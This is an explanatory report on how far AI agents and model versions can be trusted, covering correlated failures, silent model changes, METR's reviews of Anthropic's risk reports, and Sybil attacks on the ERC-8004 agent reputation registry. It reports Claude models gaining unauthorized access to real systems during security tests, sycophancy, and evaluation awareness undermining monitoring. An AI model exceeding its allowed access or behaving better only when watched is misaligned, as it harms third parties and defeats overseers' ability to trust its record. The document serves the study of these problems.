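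Correlation also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose a thousand instances each place one order a day, with an average failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the failures are independent, the company gets about one bad order a day and can keep someone available to fix it. If they all come from one rarely triggered flaw that the instances share, the company might see no bad orders for 999 days and a thousand on the next. A large supplier could trigger such a flaw by switching from selling by the piece to selling by the box without changing its order form, whereas at least one of a thousand human clerks would probably phone the supplier to check.

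Having one instance check another's work helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. If a worker makes a mistake in 1 percent of tasks and an independent checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, only 0.1 percent of tasks end up with an undetected mistake. But a checker with the same blind spot as the worker could miss nearly all of them. In the delivery example, the orchestrator that failed to question the wrong number of orders ran the same version as the researcher that reported it.

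A record also predicts well only if the next instance is configured in much the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during security tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

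Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate would be almost useless as a forecast. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Most of the other transcripts came from different situations. Predicting what happens the next time somebody makes this configuration error would require dividing the four incidents by the number of runs with the same error. Customers' experience would not be enough to predict this either, since the models in these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

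When failures share a cause, people may also dispute who is responsible for them. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, objected to a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list of criticisms, as summarized in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but their actions there also depended on their weights, which are the same weights other customers run.

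A model's behavior also varies with the kind of task, even when the weights and instructions stay the same. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Someone seeking spiritual advice who knew only the average would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

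### Different behavior under one name

All of this assumes that the name refers to the same thing from one day to the next. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. Each update produced new weights, and so strictly a new model version, but users saw the same name. A careful record of GPT-4o's behavior in March 2025 would have been misleading on April 26. The kernel's version tag would have had the same weakness if it had recorded only a name.

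Business customers can partly protect themselves. Developers usually offer dated snapshots through their APIs and promise not to change their weights. A company that tested a snapshot on 3,000 orders can keep using it until the developer withdraws it.

A model's behavior can change even when its weights do not. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first, but the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in software that prepares the model's calculations for the chips, sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word.

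Anthropic's routine tests had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated errors. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could examine. Users' reports conflicted because anyone who had one request sent to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, while others noticed nothing. A public rating of Claude Sonnet 4 that month would have averaged the experiences of people who were, in effect, using different products.

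Another party can also run a different model under the same name. Many companies sell access to models whose weights are public, and some save money by compressing the weights or changing other settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect this from the outside. An auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets of replies differ. The auditor then shuffles the replies between the sets many times, measuring the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation, and the provider is probably serving something else.

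With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77 percent of the time. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test does not show whether a provider was cheating, cutting costs openly or making a mistake, but a customer who relied on published results for Llama would have been misled in any case.

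A newer audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), examined resellers that offer unofficial access to closed models such as GPT-5. It found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers. About 46 percent of the tests to identify the model behind three of the services failed to confirm the advertised one. Some of those papers may therefore attribute results to the wrong model.

Only OpenAI has the weights of GPT-4o, so outsiders running statistical tests can't compare its replies with those of a trusted copy, only with its own earlier replies. A dishonest provider that recognizes an auditor's prompts could also evade these tests by sending those prompts to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

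A cryptographic proof can avoid both problems because it applies to a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider first publishes a commitment, a value that identifies a set of weights. The provider can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given reply. If it later changed the weights under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it could not prove new replies against the old commitment, so customers who asked for proofs would discover the change.

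The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the prototype needs about 72 times as much computing per graphics chip as running the model alone, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The team has tested it on one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for a conversation.

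Customers could request proofs for a random sample of replies, chosen after they receive them. If they choose 100 and the provider can prove them all, then by the rule of three it is probably substituting another model in no more than 3 percent of its replies. Proving every reply would multiply the provider's computing costs by 72, while proving one in a hundred would add about 72 percent. That is still expensive, but perhaps acceptable for work where a substitution could do serious harm. The proof would confirm which weights produced the reply, but customers would still need other evidence that the model behaves well.

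### METR's review of Claude

An outside forum can examine a version's record, but the developer has to answer for it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a single version, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and the review covered both the February draft and a revised draft from March.

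Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered more models and more kinds of risk. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2. The report's table of contents states that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misalignment might cause.

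The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. A new version thus inherits part of its predecessors' reputation, as a new member of a respected firm does. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This is the closest a version comes to speaking on its own behalf, although the instance that wrote the review had no memory of what other instances had done.

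On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

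These reasons matter as much as the verdict. A version's record is some evidence about a similarly trained successor if the version is safe because its training gave it good aims, but a more capable successor may not be safe if the earlier version was safe only because it could not yet do great harm. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. It also lists evaluation awareness, which means that a model may behave better when its input looks like a test than it would in real work, so a clean test record may describe only how it behaves under observation.

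METR was a forum with limited powers. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR saw much more for its second review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. It published this review alongside a wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it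 wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Because of the redactions, readers have to rely more on METR's reputation when deciding whether to trust its judgment.

Even a restricted forum can bring out facts a company has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents and found three. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it came across the transcripts of a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August no instance that had taken part was available to question, but the company had kept the transcripts and had a reason to look through them again.

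METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model. It resembles the ombudsmen Bovens describes, whose findings have consequences only if someone with more power acts on them. For a model version, that could be a regulator, a customer who chooses another model, or the developer, which can retrain the version or withdraw it from everyone at once.

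## ERC-8004: a public register of agent reputations

METR could review Claude because Anthropic gave it access. A company that wants to hire a stranger's agent for ten minutes has no such reviewer to ask. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registers meant to help such companies. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone else can rate it for later clients to see. By May 2026 the registers held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings, but most of the ratings seem to have come from a few parties using many accounts.

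### From registration to first rating

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. People write to it from addresses, which work like account numbers. An address is controlled by whoever holds its secret key, and anyone can create any number of addresses without giving a name. Writers pay a small fee for each entry. A blockchain can also store programs, called smart contracts, that anyone can run.

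*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a set of these contracts for Ethereum, a large blockchain built around smart contracts. The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week* identifies De Rossi as head of AI at MetaMask and Crapis as AI lead at the Ethereum Foundation. The contracts went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

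The standard describes three registers. The identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a description. The reputation register stores clients' ratings. The validation register is for independent checks, for instance by someone who reruns the job and forfeits a deposit if they report the result falsely.

Suppose an operator has built an agent that checks purchase orders for mistakes in units. She registers it from her address and pays the fee. The contract creates a token, a ledger entry with a single owner. It gives the token the next free number, say 5,120, and records her address as the owner. She adds a link to a file that names the agent, describes its work and lists the web addresses where other programs can reach it.

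A purchasing company finds the file, sends the agent 40 orders and pays a dollar. The company then posts a rating from its own address, giving agent 5,120 a value of 90 with the label "quality", and can attach proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner or any address she has authorized to manage the agent, but it does not check whether the company ever used the agent. The company can later revoke the rating, which marks it as revoked but does not delete it, and anyone can post a response. The next client submits a list of reviewers to the contract, which returns the average of their ratings.

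Under the first draft, a client could rate an agent only if the agent had given permission, which it did by accepting the client's task. The contracts in use have no such rule. The rule would have stopped strangers from ruining an agent's score, but an operator could have withheld permission from difficult clients or granted it to other addresses she controlled. A later draft that kept the rule, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, acknowledged that one party posing as many reviewers could still inflate a reputation.

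### What the number identifies

The number 5,120 identifies a token, and the ledger shows which address controls it. The number doesn't identify a model version or configuration, and as with other accounts, the ratings stay when the operator changes either one. A developer in the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, called the omission of the language model a big gap. Another participant noted that the standard provides no way to verify that a running agent follows its published description. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its past behavior.

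The number doesn't identify a legal person either. If MJ Rathbun had been registered under ERC-8004, Shambaugh could have left it a bad rating, but he would have learned only its owner's blockchain address.

The owner can also sell the token, and the ratings go with it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. More than four-fifths of these happened within about 34 hours of the first registration, before most agents could have earned a reputation, so those transfers probably weren't sales of reputations. A draft extension, Ethereum's *ERC 8217*, would make future sales harder to notice. It ties control of an agent's registration to a different token, so the agent can pass to a buyer while its own ownership record stays the same.

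The prospect of a sale can give the owner a reason to behave well, because a good record may raise the token's price. But an owner with a bad record can pay a fee to register again.

### Who registered

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registers on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch to May 13, 2026. They also collected the linked files, the fees people paid and records of payments to agents. The three chains had 173,473 registered agents in total. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

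Even these shares may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues counted every service that the files declared, whether or not it worked. On December 2, 2026, the monitoring site behind ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* tried to reach 2,520 computers that host agents, and 369 of them, about 15 percent, responded successfully. Some of those agents may not have been on ERC-8004.

Many registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a file, and nearly half came from transactions that registered several agents at once, in one case 182. Liu found that 394 addresses had registered the first 10,000 agents within eight hours, and could retrieve a readable file for only 72 of those agents. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents did have a valid file, but about 49,000 registrations, nearly all of them on that chain, use the same stock description of a trading agent. Reserving a number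 before the agent is ready isn't dishonest, and people do the same with web addresses, but it makes the registration count a poor measure of how many agents are for hire.

### One party, many reviewers

Sybil identities are identities that one party creates to pass as many independent parties. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities, and John Douceur introduced it to computer science in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He asked whether a network can verify that two identities belong to different parties when no central authority vouches for them.

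A network can require every identity to prove that it has some resource, such as enough computing power to solve a puzzle in a minute. A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as 50 members. If the network tests identities at different times, the party can reuse the same computers for each test and create as many identities as it likes. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because a party with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate.

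A reviewer on ERC-8004 only has to pay a fee to post a rating. The fee can't be reused the way a computer can, so a party's budget limits how many ratings it can post. But at the median fee on Base, $10 pays for about 3,700 ratings.

A new address needs money for fees before it can do anything, and the ledger shows where that money came from. Xiong and colleagues used this record to find Sybil identities, tracing each reviewer back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. If several reviewers' trails led to the same address, on one chain or across chains, they flagged those reviewers as Sybil identities. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and examined the ratings that remained.

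| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder is only circumstantial evidence, because two strangers who buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange may both receive their first funds from the exchange's address. Xiong and colleagues disregarded funders that were smart contracts but do not mention excluding exchanges, so the flagged group may include honest reviewers. The test also misses anyone who funds each address from a different source.

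The behavior of the largest groups is much stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Of their scores, 73 percent were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. Customers don't behave like this, but these cases do not show that every flagged reviewer is fake.

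Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 percent of the 770 ratings on Base that came with proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. They infer that the proof is worthless because the contract never verifies it. However, 669 of these ratings cited a payment that really took place, and at least 612 of those must have been flagged. The reviewers may have copied details of other people's payments or paid agents they owned, but some may have been real customers who happened to share a funder. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with suspicious funding, and the share who are fake could be lower or higher.

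Other signs of a problem are visible without tracing funds. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a file when the study ended, so a client could not have learned from the register what they did or how to reach them. At least 95 percent of the ratings on each chain came without evidence of a payment or a task. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept, although some of the others may have used free agents or paid in another way.

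The damage on Ethereum looks smaller, since most rated agents there kept at least one rating after the flagged ones were removed. But it was concentrated on the agents that clients were most likely to hire. Among rated agents that listed a service, 81 percent had ratings from flagged reviewers. Where other ratings remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical agent's score by 15.9 points.

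### How one rating moves an average

The reputation contract calculates a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating, positive or negative, up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros. Suppose agent 5,120 has 99 ratings of 90, which add up to 8,910. A competitor posts a single rating of −8,910. The total is now 0, and so is the average. In general, one rating can move the average of n ratings from m to any target t if its value is

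(n + 1)t − nm.

The same formula also gives the rating needed to raise an average. An agent with 99 ratings of 40 can reach an average of 95 with one rating of 5,540 (100 × 95 − 99 × 40). A long record gives no protection, because the attacker can choose a larger number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

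Averages can also mislead when nobody is attacking the system. ERC-8004 lets reviewers record any measure they like, and 732 entries on Base record an agent's revenue, with an average of about $1,640. An agent with nine quality ratings of 80 and one revenue entry of $1,640 would have an overall average of 236. Including response times in milliseconds would be worse, because slower agents would get higher scores. Clients can request only the ratings with a particular label, but reviewers use labels inconsistently. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

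An obvious fix is to limit ratings to between 0 and 100. An attacker then needs more ratings to raise an agent's average, but still not many. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 can reach 90 with ten more ratings of 100, which cost 2.7 cents on Base. Most agents need even fewer because they have so few ratings to begin with. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each chain needed only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

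Replacing the average with the median, the middle rating when all are in order, would make a single extreme rating harmless, but it would not stop someone from submitting many ratings under cheap identities. If ten honest clients have each given an agent 80, eleven false ratings of 100, which cost about 3 cents in total, raise the median to 100.

Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with what agents earn. The median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. An attack is therefore cheap compared with the business it could affect, but such low earnings also suggest that very little business depended on these scores.

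### The case for the standard

De Rossi and Crapis designed ERC-8004 to make signals public in a common format and leave the scoring to others. It never offered the plain average of all ratings as a measure of trust. A client has to specify whose ratings to include, and the standard warns that results without such a filter are open to Sybil attacks. If the purchasing company includes only ratings from ten firms it already knows, no stranger's rating can affect the result. The register then works somewhat like the diamond dealers' community, whose members tell each other how other members have behaved.

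But the standard was meant to help parties who have no such connections. A newcomer who doesn't know any of the reviewers needs someone to rate them, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to do this had not yet appeared. They mention one company, Helixa, that ignores the plain average and computes its own score for agents on Base, but that score helps only clients who use Helixa.

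The defenders' better argument is that the design's register of independent checks, meant for high-stakes work, was missing. In April 2026 Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it as running only on test networks, and Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the three chains they studied. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation contracts. According to 0G Labs (2026), the same two contracts went live on the 0G chain when the official project added that chain in June. A draft companion standard, Ethereum's *ERC 8126*, describes how verifiers could examine a registered agent's code, website and wallet and post a risk score to the missing register. Clients would still have to decide which verifiers to trust, but a few verifiers are easier to get to know than thousands of anonymous reviewers.

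The registers have grown a great deal since May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a June study, covered 386,665 identities, and ASPERN counted 2,361,344 registrations in December, though both figures may include chains that Xiong and colleagues left out. ASPERN's figures do not suggest that the ratings have improved. Ten addresses had written 34 percent of the 912,753 agent ratings ASPERN had read, some of which may come from other systems, and 92 percent of rated agents had only one reviewer.

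Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper using its comments. Several of their recommendations would be simple to adopt. The standard could define a test for whether an agent is active, so that search tools could hide placeholders, and set a unit and range for each label. It could also limit how much one reviewer's ratings count, since a single address on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

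They advise against carrying reputations from one chain to another until the ratings on each are sound. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, would link an agent's registrations on different chains and keep any penalty attached to the agent even if its owner removed the link. That would make a bad record harder to escape, but it would also let a false good record carry over to other chains.

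Fake reviewers are harder to stop. Xiong and colleagues would require each rating to refer to a payment that the contract can verify. An operator could get around this by paying her own agent from a spare address, because the money comes back to her. If a marketplace kept 5 percent of a one-dollar job, a false rating would cost her 5 cents plus the fee, roughly 20 times the present cost on Base but still very little. Xiong and colleagues also suggest requiring deposits, which reviewers would lose if someone successfully disputed their ratings, and giving more weight to reviewers with a verified identity. Verified identities fit Douceur's result best, but someone has to verify them, and De Rossi and colleagues designed the register so that nobody would need permission to join.

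## When an agent gains by abandoning its reputation

Even if every rating on ERC-8004 were genuine, an operator whose agent had cheated its clients could register it again for a small fee and start with a clean record. Economists studied this problem on the early internet, where people could change their names just as easily. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can shed a bad reputation for free.

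### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives.

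With permanent names, a simple rule sustains cooperation. Players cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so on average cheating has no net gain if the player is at least 50 percent likely to still be playing.

This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and nobody can tell them from a real newcomer. If players cooperate with newcomers, cheating carries no penalty. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether once anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one accidental keypress would end cooperation for everybody. The remaining option is to treat new names worse than old ones with clean records, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Veterans cheat in a certain share of their meetings with newcomers,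 and the newcomers have to cooperate anyway.

Call that share q. A cheat who returns as a newcomer gets 2 points less whenever a veteran cheats them, and also gives up the chance to take an extra point from other newcomers. In a large group where nobody makes mistakes, the expected loss cancels the 1-point gain from cheating when

q(1 − α)(2 − α) = 1.

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and q is about 0.58. A real newcomer can then expect a small loss in the first round. Over a whole stay, each player loses only about half a point out of a possible ten, because veterans recover some of their dues from later newcomers.

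Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium (an arrangement every player has reason to follow) does substantially better than one that treats newcomers worse until they earn trust. A community where new names are free therefore can't avoid the resulting loss by finding a cleverer rule for treating strangers. Real communities treat newcomers this way too. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's check to clear before sending the goods, and people trading Magic cards expected whoever had no reputation to send theirs first.

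One solution is to charge for each name. The fee wastes nothing, since somebody receives the money, but no single fee suits everybody. Suppose a dollar matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one. If a fee takes 1 point from the wealthy player, just enough to cancel the gain from cheating, it takes 100 points from the poor player. The poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points from the whole game, so they will stay away.

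Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who people are and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community. Cryptography can let the intermediary certify a pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members can then welcome certified newcomers and distrust everyone else, because people who cheat can't get a second certified pseudonym for that community, even though their identities stay private.

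### Discipline and temptation

In that game, a player who cheats gains 1 point whether its name is old or new. In most markets, clients entrust more to a seller with a good record, so a good reputation makes cheating more profitable. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) modeled this effect in *Tempting the Agent*, with AI agent markets such as ERC-8004 in mind.

In their model, a reputation has a level F, which measures how good the ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. An agent with only two ratings, both perfect, has a high F and a low M. F and M together determine v(F, M), the value that clients entrust to the agent in one period. It rises with both and is zero if either is zero. Better ratings also add more to v when a longer record supports them.

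In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats, taking what it can and starting again with a poor reputation. The market may require a stake, money the agent deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v(1,1) | Value handled per period with the best possible reputation | 100 |
| θ | Share of that value the agent can take by cheating | 0.6 |
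| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the value handled | 0.1 |
| kR | Fixed cost of starting again after cheating | 10 |
| kS | Stake, as a share of the value handled | to be found |
| a | Cost of tying up one unit of stake for one period | 0.05 |

The payoffs for one period are then

honest work: f·v − a·kS·v − the cost of effort

cheating: θ·v − kS·v − kR

"Honest" has a narrow meaning here. An agent that does careless work but leaves its clients' money alone is still honest, and the model treats the quality of its work as a separate choice. Without a stake, and with no effort, the example values give these payoffs:

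| Value handled | Honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −4 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

The cost of starting again deters an agent that handles less than 20 of business. Beyond that, every further 10 of business adds 6 to the payoff from cheating and only 1 to the payoff from honest work. Over a single period, the agents with the best reputations therefore have the most to gain from cheating.

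A large enough stake removes the temptation. Setting the two payoffs equal at the best possible reputation, and solving for the stake, gives

kS = [θ − f − kR/v(1,1)] / (1 − a)

= (0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 0.95 ≈ 0.42.

An agent that handles 100 must therefore deposit about 42.1. If it cheats, it takes 60 but loses the deposit and pays 10 to start again, which leaves 7.9. Honest work earns 10 and costs 2.1 for tying up the deposit, which also leaves 7.9. The required deposit rises with the share the agent can take and the cost of tying up the deposit, and falls with the pay for honest work and the cost of starting again.

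### What the future changes

The threshold leaves out everything after the current period, including the income that an honest agent keeps and a cheat loses. Gatta and colleagues include that income by counting each unit earned next period as β units today, with β closer to 1 when clients arrive more often.

In the simplest case, reputations barely change from one period to the next. An honest agent that handles 100 keeps handling 100, and a cheat stays near the bottom permanently. Without a stake, β has the same role as d, the chance of another task, in the earlier calculation of when an agent gains more by staying honest. The payoffs are also the same, 10 per period for honest work and 50 once for cheating, so the agent stays honest if β is above about 0.8. With β at 0.9, honest work is worth 100 in total.

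In this slow case, and without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ is above the threshold f/(1 − β), and less tempting if θ is below it. In the example, θ is 0.6, and the threshold is 1 when β is 0.9 and 0.5 when β is 0.8. A better reputation therefore makes cheating less tempting for the patient agent but more tempting for the impatient one.

The slow case is optimistic because it assumes that an agent that cheats never recovers. Suppose an agent with β at 0.9 can cheat, then earn nothing until it returns to handling 100 after k periods. Cheating is then worth 50 + 100 × 0.9ᵏ, which is more than the 100 from staying honest if k is 6 or less. Fake ratings as cheap as those Xiong and colleagues found on ERC-8004 could make k very small.

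The cost of a stake also adds up over time. A cheat loses each unit once, while an honest agent pays a every period, or a/(1 − β) in total. If a is 0.05, each unit costs the honest agent half as much as it costs the cheat when β is 0.9, and twice as much when β is 0.975. At the higher β, raising the stake can therefore make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. In the slow case, however, Gatta and colleagues show that a higher stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a is smaller than f, because an agent that patient, with that much business, has too much future income to lose.

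They also solved the full model numerically, with θ at 0.7, f at 0.06, and a restart cost of 5 percent of the most an agent could handle. Raising either the stake or β generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. In one example where reputations changed slowly, with β at 0.9 and a at 0.03, cheating was profitable at some reputations without a stake and at none once the stake was high enough. Their formula for slow-changing reputations gives a necessary stake of about 8 percent of the value handled in that example, compared with 61 percent under the one-period threshold. A market that used the one-period threshold would demand a far larger stake than it needed from operators who care about the future. The formula becomes less accurate when reputations change quickly.

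Too high a stake can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues proved that, for agents that never cheat, raising the stake can lower the effort they find worthwhile but never increases it, because the stake reduces the profit from the extra business that good work would attract. Effort also tends to fall as an agent's rating rises, because the agent has less left to gain, and to increase as its record gets longer. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

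Cheating was generally profitable at more reputation levels when the agent could keep its name with a lower rating than when it had to start over. If each period's feedback counts for a tenth of the rating, an agent with a rating F of 0.9 falls only to 0.81 after cheating and getting the worst possible feedback, and it keeps its long record. In a real market, a cheat can choose between keeping the damaged name and taking a new one, so the market has to make both unattractive.

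Evidence from human sellers supports part of this. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers on eBay and found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5 percent into a decline of 8 percent. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a good reputation before they left, but others may have been failing at the business. The pattern looks more like Friedman and Resnick's cheat, who abandons a name that is already bad, than like a top-rated seller who cheats buyers and disappears while its reputation is at its highest.

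### Whom the loss disciplines

All of these results depend on a decision-maker who values income beyond the present task. Gatta and colleagues describe this decision-maker as "the agent or the entity controlling it", but for AI agents the two are very different. As in the earlier calculation, an instance that ends with its task has no future income to lose. The operator deposits the stake and can register a new agent, so the model fits the operator much better than the instance. This is true whether or not language models themselves respond to sanctions.

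*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a design for economies of AI agents in which penalties fall on an agent's human owner, who can lose the stake, the agent's reputation and the right to deploy new agents. The last penalty is the most severe, but it works only if the system can recognize an owner who returns under a new name.

An operator may also be punished for something they did not choose. In the model, cheating is a decision, but the purchasing instance that ordered 400 boxes misread a form, and MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack. The threat of losing a stake cannot deter a misreading, but it gives the operator a reason to test the agent and check its orders. The right stake for that purpose depends on the harm the errors do and the cost of the precautions, which the formula does not include.

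Operators have another advantage that the model leaves out. In the model, a cheat has to rebuild its reputation from almost nothing, but an operator with several agents can let one cheat and move its business to another that already has a good record. Gatta and colleagues mention that one party may run many identities, but leave the problem as an extension. Until someone links those identities, the operator risks only one of its reputations at a time.

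### What each remedy costs an honest newcomer

Suppose the operator of agent 5,120 has no record yet and wants to handle up to $100 of her clients' money at a time. With the example values, the one-period threshold would require a $42 stake. She gets the stake back when she leaves, but tying it up costs her $2.10 per period out of a $10 fee. If she starts with only $20 of business, the restart cost already deters cheating, but a flat 42 percent rule would tie up $8.40. A rate that rose with the value handled would be fairer to small operators.

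She also has to trust whoever decides that an agent has cheated, because a wrong verdict costs her the stake. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback of bonds, which, unlike entry fees, need a central authority to rule on misconduct.

The formula also assumes that the market catches every cheat. *AgentCity* (2026), another design for agent economies, allows for imperfect detection. For work in the correct format but with subtly wrong content, it puts the chance of detection near zero for a simple check that the output hasn't changed, at 33 to 67 percent for comparing several agents' results, and at 70 to 90 percent for human review. Suppose a cheat pays the stake and the restart cost only if caught, with probability p. The one-period threshold becomes

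kS = [θ − f − p·kR/v(1,1)] / (p − a).

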